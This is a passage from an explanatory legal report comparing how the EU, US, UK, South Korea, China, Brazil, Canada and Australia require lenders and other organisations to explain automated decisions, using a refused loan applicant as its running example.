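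Most of the Act's rules on explanation concern what the provider must tell the deployer and regulators. Article 11 requires technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises and the relevance of its parameters. Regulators may inspect this file, but applicants have no right to see it. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), will let smaller companies use a simplified form of this documentation.

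Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This qualification lets a provider argue that its system has no such ability to describe. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. A loan officer at the bank who receives only a score and a recommendation probably has too little information to do this.

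Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*, the deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and explain the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

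Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, but it also applies well beyond credit, in areas such as recruitment and education. Its wording requires less explanation of the model itself than the Directive's does. A bank might explain that the software recommended refusal, that an officer reviewed the recommendation, and that the delinquency and recent inquiries were decisive. Article 86 does not clearly entitle the applicant to learn how the system arrived at its recommendation. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so in lending it may add little to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 86, which leaves penalties largely to national law.

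### When the AI Act applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 11, 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws.

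The amendment did not change or postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. The right to an explanation therefore formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*.

The refused applicant probably cannot use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which gives Annex III systems that status, has been postponed. The applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the European Union described the delay as covering the obligations in Chapter III, which does not contain Article 86.

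The bank has a better argument under the amended Article 111(2). For high-risk systems that came onto the market before the new date, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts almost every scoring system now in use from Article 86, even after December 2027, unless its design changes significantly. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the preamble to the amendment describes it as relief for providers and discusses design, certification and sale. Until a court does so, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

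### Enforcement

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which France's regulator passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

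The AP found that Uber had broken Article 22 by taking these decisions without human involvement, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. The French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions affected drivers significantly because they could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, in a statement quoted by PPC Land.

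Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations and said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate because low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 percent, and the published summary does not divide it between the two breaches. The case shows that regulators will punish companies heavily for making such decisions without human involvement. It gives much less guidance on what a good explanation looks like, because the information breach concerned the general information Uber gave drivers.

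Smaller cases are closer to the loan applicant's situation. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good SCHUFA score. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring procedure. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in 2025 for failing to adequately explain automated credit card refusals. PPC Land also reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, and that Austria's regulator had ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 two months earlier.

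Many people do not know their rights well enough to complain. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. The same month, the AP opened a consultation on draft guidance about the right to an explanation. The draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how trade secrets limit disclosure.

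### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to digital laws. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The new version would instead list the conditions under which organisations may take such decisions. One condition would still be that the decision is necessary for a contract, but a bank could meet it even if a person could have taken the decision. At present, a bank with loan officers has difficulty arguing that full automation is necessary.

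The change would make automated refusals easier to justify, but applicants would keep the right to have them explained. If banks took loan officers out of more decisions, they could owe more explanations under Article 15(1)(h). The Commission also proposed letting controllers reject access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might invoke that rule against an applicant who wants material for a lawsuit. PPC Land still described the new Article 22 as a proposal in August 2026. The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules came from the same package but did not amend the GDPR.

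### What the applicant can demand

In December 2026, the refused applicant has several possible claims and must direct some of them to the credit bureau instead of the bank.

| What the applicant can demand | From whom | Legal basis | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the personal data held | Bank and bureau, each for its own data | GDPR, Article 15(1) and (3) | None as to how the bank took the decision |
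| Correction of a false entry | Whoever holds it | GDPR, Article 16 | The entry is inaccurate |
| An explanation of the procedure, principles and result | The bank if its own system decided, or the bureau if the bank drew strongly on its score | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision was solely automated |
| Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | The same | GDPR, Article 22(3) | The decision was solely automated and relied on contract or consent |
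| An explanation of the credit assessment, and a review | The bank | National law implementing Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive | The assessment involved automated processing |
| An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The bank | AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful before December 2027, and possibly later for older systems |

The request to the bank under national consumer credit law is the best place to start, because the applicant does not have to show that software made the decision alone. It makes sense to send access requests to the bank and the bureau at the same time. Under the GDPR, they normally have one month to reply, or up to three months for complex requests, and usually cannot charge a fee. The bank's explanation might show that the delinquency counted against the applicant, and the bureau's copy of the file would show which debt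 was involved and who reported it.

If the debt belongs to someone else, the applicant can have the entry corrected and ask the bank to review the refusal. If the bank says only that the score was too low, or cites a trade secret, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority under Article 77 of the GDPR or go to court under Article 79. None of these provisions entitles the applicant to the loan. Even if the bank corrects the file, explains its rule and has an officer review the case, it can still refuse because of the recent inquiries.

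## What United States law requires

In the United States, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a program or a loan officer made the decision. Applicants therefore do not have to show that the decision was solely automated, as they might have to under the GDPR. Outside credit, no federal law gives people a general right to an explanation of an automated decision. California and Colorado have written broader rules, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027.

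### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amendments in 1976 added race, religion, age and several other grounds. The amendments also required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. According to the wording reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

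Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the notice must give the "principal reasons", and these must "accurately describe" factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number but thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the delinquency and the recent inquiries were both principal reasons for refusing the applicant, the bank must list both, even if the delinquency alone would have been enough.

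The bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Applicants therefore have to guess how factors counted when they interact, as the short credit history and high use of credit do in the running example. A notice could accurately list both without telling the applicant that paying down the card balance would remove the problem.

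Many lenders combine scoring software with human judgment. Their reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender must cite factors in the score. If the applicant passed that stage but a loan officer then refused the application, the lender must cite what the officer reviewed. If a middling score led to a review by an officer, who then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

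The CFPB also gives two example methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose the applicant earned 10 points for payment record and 5 for inquiries. If borderline applicants average 20 on each, the applicant falls further short on inquiries (15 points) than on payment record (10 points). If all applicants average 45 for payment record and 25 for inquiries, the applicant falls further short on payment record (35 points) than on inquiries (20 points). Lenders may use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these. But both examples assume that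 each factor has its own points, and the interpretation does not explain how to make the comparison for a gradient-boosted model.

### The credit score's key factors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second set of disclosures. A bank that relied on a credit report must tell the applicant so and name the bureau that supplied it. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

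These factors explain the bureau's score, which may be only one input to the bank's decision. The bureau might have marked the applicant down mainly for high use of credit, while the bank refused because of the delinquency. The CFPB therefore does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the bank's own reasons. The bank also cannot only say that it consulted a credit file. If it refused because of delinquent debts in the file, it must tell the applicant so.

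The FCRA also lets a refused applicant get a free copy of the file and dispute any errors in it. These rights depend on how the lender obtained its information, including any rental history it checked (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

### What the two purposes demand

Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants what to correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both purposes and the text of the regulation require the stated reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision. A false reason would lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing and could hide a factor that the lender would have trouble defending.

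Both purposes require an accurate notice, but their other requirements differ. To discourage discrimination, a notice has to name the real factor even if the applicant can do nothing about it. This helps explain why a lender must disclose a factor as odd as the age of a car. However, a single notice cannot reveal a pattern of discrimination.

The notice must give detail that applicants can act on if it is to teach them something. "Length of residence" is barely enough, and "delinquent credit obligations" is useful mainly because the applicant can look up the debt. Regulation B mostly requires only that the notice name the right factors, which serves the first purpose better than the second.

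### The circulars on complex algorithms

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It did not accept a lender's failure to understand its own model as a defence.

A second CFPB circular, issued in September 2023, covered the sample notices attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons for a lender to tick. In the text reposted by Compliance Alliance, the CFPB said adverse action notices promote fairness and equal opportunity, and warned lenders against ticking a reason that did not reflect the real one. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague.

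The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The circulars had interpreted the law without adding to it, so lenders must still give reasons. Part of the second circular's guidance also appears in Regulation B's appendix. According to the copy on CustomsMobile in August 2026, a lender does not comply by checking the closest reason on the form if it used a different factor. For instance, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

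Lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit statement about complex models or its advice on how much detail to give about unusual data. A court could still reach the same conclusions, because the regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

### The 2026 rule and what still binds lenders

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B again, this time to reject the "effects test" for discrimination, which the regulation had recognised for almost fifty years. Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that fell much harder on a protected group, even if it intended no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

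The CFPB's rule amending Regulation B has an effective date of 21 July 2026, and a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn it, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The amended interpretation still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people. In November, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

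The change makes an accurate notice less useful as evidence. An applicant might learn that a lender refused them because of their rental history, and that this factor excludes far more people of one ethnic group than of another. Under the amended rule, they would still need proof of intent for a claim under ECOA. NCLC notes that courts can reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, and that applicants may still have claims under state law or, for housing loans, under the Fair Housing Act.

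A separate rule in May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. That will make it harder to compare lenders' reasons across many denials.

Lenders must still explain individual refusals after both changes. According to NCLC, the April rule did not change section 1002.9, which contains the rules on adverse action notices. Lenders must still comply with that section, ECOA and the FCRA's disclosure rules, whatever kind of model they use. The official interpretation also remains in effect, and ECOA protects lenders that rely on it in good faith. An applicant who receives false reasons, or none, can sue for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

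### Model risk at banks

Bank supervisors also have an interest in whether a bank understands its models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance does not bind even those banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", in a statement quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank whose model left it unable to give accurate reasons for refusing credit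 could be violating Regulation B, so that regulation may now give supervisors a firmer basis than the guidance for objecting to an opaque credit model.

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It therefore covers a gradient-boosted credit model but not a language model that drafts the refusal letter. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

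### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come under the state's consumer privacy act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision without human involvement, in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Small businesses below all of the privacy act's thresholds are exempt.

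Before a covered business uses the technology, it must notify people and describe which categories of personal information affect the output and how it will use that output. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, including the system's parameters and its output about them. This goes further than Regulation B, which only requires lenders to name the factors. The business must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, including for certain hiring tools.

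These rules may do little for the refused loan applicant, even though they list lending. The privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and that includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software without human review has a better chance of using the rules.

### Colorado

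Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, though the law firm warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

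Colorado sets a lower threshold than California. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A lending decision can be covered even if a loan officer is involved.

Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. People can correct inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

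Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to disclose their reasons for an adverse decision, but the new statute requires them to describe only the decision and the system's role in it. It mentions the principal factors behind an output only as something the human reviewer must be able to understand. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. The statute's wording is narrower. It requires companies to disclose the types and sources of data and, separately, to explain how to request the data itself.

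The state and federal laws help a refused applicant most in combination. ECOA entitles the applicant to the reasons for the refusal, and Colorado law adds information about the system's role and a route to human review. A lender can put all of this in one notice, but a federal notice satisfies the state law only if it includes the additional information Colorado requires.

Colorado has now adopted detailed rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when companies can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Enforcement may be lenient at first, because the state plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this statement does not bind future decisions, and wanted a grace period of at least twelve months (Crenshaw, *Comments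 on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for exempting many industries and letting only the attorney general enforce it. An applicant can sue a lender under ECOA for withholding its reasons, but cannot sue under the Colorado law for a missing description of the software.

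### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI mainly by reviewing whether devices are safe and effective. It does not give patients a right to an explanation of a device's output. In 2024 it published nonbinding transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators. These recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, also nonbinding, on what developers should include in device labels and applications for approval.

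Explanation has more legal force in deciding which software the FDA regulates. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, which excludes the radiology products that make up most of the AI devices on the FDA's list. Their developers must show the FDA that the products work, but can often do so with test results, even if nobody can explain how the model analyses a particular scan.

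## What other countries require

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the article on automated decisions. South Korea, China, Brazil and the Canadian province of Quebec have put comparable rights into their data protection laws. Australia will instead require organisations to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies.

### The United Kingdom

The UK GDPR is the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Articles 22A to 22D replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the new rules as more permissive and notes that they do not apply retroactively.

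A UK bank can now refuse a loan automatically without the applicant's consent and without showing that full automation is necessary for the contract. Restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The bank also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes Parliament has approved in advance.

In return, Article 22C requires the bank to give the applicant information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The article does not specify what the information must contain. Ministers can use regulations to add to these safeguards and to define what counts as meaningful human involvement, but not to amend Article 22C itself.

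The data protection regulator proposed a fairly demanding reading in draft guidance in March. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the information must concern the actual outcome, so a bank cannot simply repeat its privacy notice. A refused loan applicant might need to know which data the bank processed, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. The draft says organisations "must" explain the rationale for the individual decision, but only that they "should" list the contributing factors and disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result. In the regulator's guidance, "must" normally marks a legal duty and "should" marks expected good practice. The items under "should" are the ones that would help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's delinquency.

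None of this applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), involvement is meaningful only if the person reviews the case before the decision takes effect, understands the system's logic and limits, and has authority to change the result. Occasional spot checks do not count. The EU's GDPR also leaves out decisions with meaningful human involvement. An EU consumer credit directive now narrows that gap, but the EU adopted it after the UK left. UK courts are also free to depart from the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, which the CJEU delivered after Brexit.

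The guidance is not final. It is meant to inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The new Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the Commission's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Meanwhile, organisations can use the ICO's older guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute. It is voluntary and broader than Article 22C, since it covers who is responsible for a decision and how the organisation checked the system for fairness and safety, as well as the reasons for the result.

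In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, rather than guidance alone (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). It objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. A bank that buys a scoring model has the same problem with explanations, because it owes them to the applicant but the supplier knows how the model works.

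### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Global AI Governance South Korea* (Choi, Ko and colleagues) calls it the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Companies that offer such systems must provide a "meaningful explanation" of their outcomes, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Under Article 34, the explanation must also cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. A bank with an opaque model could try to use that qualification as a defence, one the CJEU has ruled out under the GDPR.

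Article 34 of Korea's AI Framework Act requires a company to have a plan for explaining results, but does not clearly entitle a refused applicant to an explanation. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree would require companies to post the key points of their explanation methods online. The public would learn how a company intends to explain its decisions, but not why it refused a particular applicant. The science and ICT minister can investigate complaints, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, and can order a company to correct a breach. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

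In South Korea, individuals' rights over automated decisions come from laws older than the AI Basic Act. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse to be subject to one. The Credit Information Act has a more specific rule for lending, which is considerably more useful to a refused applicant than the AI Basic Act. Under its Article 36-2, an applicant can ask whether a lender or credit bureau used an automated assessment, what the result was, and which main criteria and data it used. They can then submit information in their favour, have errors corrected and ask for a new calculation.

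### China

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and reject the decision if it was made only by automated means. The article does not specify what the explanation must contain, so a bank could argue that a general description of its scoring is enough. If the bank rejects an applicant's request, the applicant can sue. Companies can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches of the law.

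Separate rules, in force since March 2022, govern the recommendation algorithms that online services use to select and rank content, products or orders. Services must tell users that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a service has attached to them. If an algorithm significantly affects a user's rights, the service must also explain it. The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan.

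Services that could influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The filing includes a self-assessment that users do not see, so officials can learn much more about a ranking system than the people it ranks can.

### Brazil and Canada

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to have a solely automated decision reviewed, and expressly includes decisions that define a credit profile. On request, the organisation must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used. The law originally required a human to carry out the review, but the government removed that requirement before the law took effect. A bank can therefore argue that running a credit application through a second program counts as a review.

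In Brazil, the organisation can withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An audit could expose an unfair rule, but it would not tell the applicant why the bank refused the loan. The Superior Court of Justice has also held that lenders may use credit scores without consent, but that consumers have the right to ask which personal information went into the score and where it came from, which would let a borrower discover another person's debt in their file.

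Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, is one of the clearest provisions anywhere on explaining automated decisions. A company that makes a fully automated decision about a person must tell them so no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the result. It must also tell the person about the right to correct that information, and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Canada's federal privacy act, which governs banks, has no equivalent section, so a Quebec borrower may be better protected at a provincially regulated credit union.

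Canada's federal government has set stricter rules for itself. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Departments must assess each system's likely impact before using it, publish the assessment, and give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. The requirements get stricter as the impact level rises. The directive is an internal policy enforced through management measures, not fines, and it does not bind companies.

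### Australia

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the program need not be AI. The privacy regulator's guidance includes spreadsheets with automated formulas. The duty still applies to a bank that has an officer sign off on each refusal if the officer relies heavily on a score.

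The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds they help people make. It generally does not have to describe how an algorithm works. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* notes that the duty covers decisions made after the start date, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

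The refused applicant, like anyone else who read such a policy, would learn that the bank uses repayment history to assess loans automatically. The change gives nobody a right to reasons or to human review. The Privacy Act's older credit reporting rules require a little more. A lender that refuses credit because of a bureau's information must tell the applicant so and name the bureau.

Organisations that breach the Act's transparency requirements face penalties of up to A$66,000, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*. The regulator, the OAIC (2026), announced its first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December, a week before the new duty begins.

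### What financial supervisors accept instead

Data protection law focuses on the applicant, while financial supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank understands its own risks. Some supervisors will accept substitutes for an explanation.

Few countries have written specific rules on explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from five countries and found that only a couple of the documents mention it explicitly. Most require it indirectly, for example by calling for senior managers to understand and challenge a model. The authorities differ most over models bought from outside suppliers. Japan lets a bank validate such a model with the best information available, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

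The International Association of Insurance Supervisors says insurers can use only simple models, use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one, or deploy a complex model with a tool such as SHAP while recognising that tool's limitations. If none of this makes the model explainable enough, insurers should document other controls, such as human oversight and stricter data management.

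Singapore and Hong Kong also vary their expectations according to how AI is used. Under principles issued in 2018 by Singapore's central bank, MAS, customers can ask which data affected an AI-driven decision and how, and can appeal against it. Singapore's general AI framework of 2020 suggests that if an organisation cannot practicably explain a model, it can document whether the model gives repeatable results. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority wants explainability in proportion to an application's importance. It expects banks to keep a person in control of the output of customer-facing generative AI, at least in the early stages.

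Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would go further and let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be small and the model clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would have to test the model frequently, possibly using outsiders, and have automatic "circuit breakers" to stop it in extreme conditions. Where a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing it only for certain exposures, or tightening the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Once Basel III is fully phased in, a bank whose risk-weighted assets come to 100 million euros by the standard method must count at least 72.5 million, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

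They argue that a ban on such models could prevent banks from managing risk as well as they might. Their argument depends on how often complex models are much better, and they cite a Canadian report that casts doubt on that. The safeguards also protect the bank and its depositors more than the applicant. For example, a model can give perfectly repeatable results and still refuse an applicant every time because of a debt that isn't theirs. A waiver from a banking supervisor would not release a lender from its duties under consumer or data protection law.

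### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Who owes it, and to whom | What they must disclose | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Controller, to the person, on request | Procedure, principles and result | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Lender, to the consumer, on request | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Set by national law |
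| EU: AI Act, Article 86 (start disputed) | Decision based on a high-risk system | Deployer, to the affected person, on request | System's role and main elements of the decision | Largely national law |
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal or worsening of credit, with or without AI | Lender, to the applicant, by notice | Principal reasons, or the right to request them | Damages, including up to $10,000 punitive |
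| California, from January 2027 | Significant decision without human involvement | Business, to the consumer, by prior notice and on request | Data categories, then parameters and output | Civil penalties |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Output materially influences an adverse decision | Deployer, to the person, within 30 days | The decision and the system's role | Action by the attorney general |
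| UK: UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated significant decision | Controller, to the person | Information about the decision | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Company offering the system, to users | Results, main criteria and training data, if feasible | Up to 30 million won for defying an order |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Fully automated decision | Controller, to the person, on request | Explanation of the decision | Up to 30 million won |
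| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Automated decision with major influence | Organisation handling the data, to the person, on request | An explanation, content unspecified | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| Australia: Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Program makes or substantially contributes to a significant decision | Organisation, to the public | Kinds of data and decisions | Up to A$66,000 |
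| Brazil: LGPD, Article 20 | Solely automated decision | Controller, to the person, on request | Criteria and procedures | Up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais |
| Quebec: section 12.1 | Solely automated decision | Company, to the person, by notice and on request | Use of automation, then data, reasons and main factors | Up to C$10 million or 2% of turnover in administrative penalties |
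| Canada: federal directive | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Federal department, to the person | How and why it reached the decision | Internal measures |

Most of the data protection laws require people to ask for reasons. Someone who does not know that software refused them, or that they have a right to reasons, is unlikely to ask. American lenders must write to every refused applicant, which reaches people who would never have asked but also encourages standard phrases. Quebec's mixture of automatic notice and reasons on request seems better than either, because the notice tells people that software made the decision and that they can ask about it.

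Laws that apply to a wide range of decisions usually require little disclosure. Those in Australia and Colorado cover decisions in many areas of life, including those in which a person took part, but neither requires reasons for an individual result. Most laws that require reasons whether or not a person was involved cover a single field, such as consumer credit or federal administration. Article 86 of the AI Act is the main attempt to combine wide coverage with individual explanations, but its application is still in doubt.

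No law in the table lays down a test for whether an explanation matches the model, even where the explanation has to be accurate.

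## How the methods used in industry produce an explanation

None of these laws prescribes a method, so each lender has to choose one. Sovrano and colleagues reviewed 30 surveys of post hoc methods and found more than 100 algorithms, but about 82 percent of them appeared in fewer than five of the surveys. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search are among the few that appear often. Scorecards and additive models need no separate procedure, because the explanation comes from the same arithmetic as the score.

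The refused applicant's file shows how the answers differ. Suppose an approved profile, with none of the four problems in that file, has a risk score of 0. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the delinquency adds 3 to the score and the recent inquiries add 2.5. The short credit history and high use of credit add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone. The applicant therefore scores 9.5. Suppose also, as an addition to their example, that the bank refuses anyone who scores above 6.

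### Scorecards

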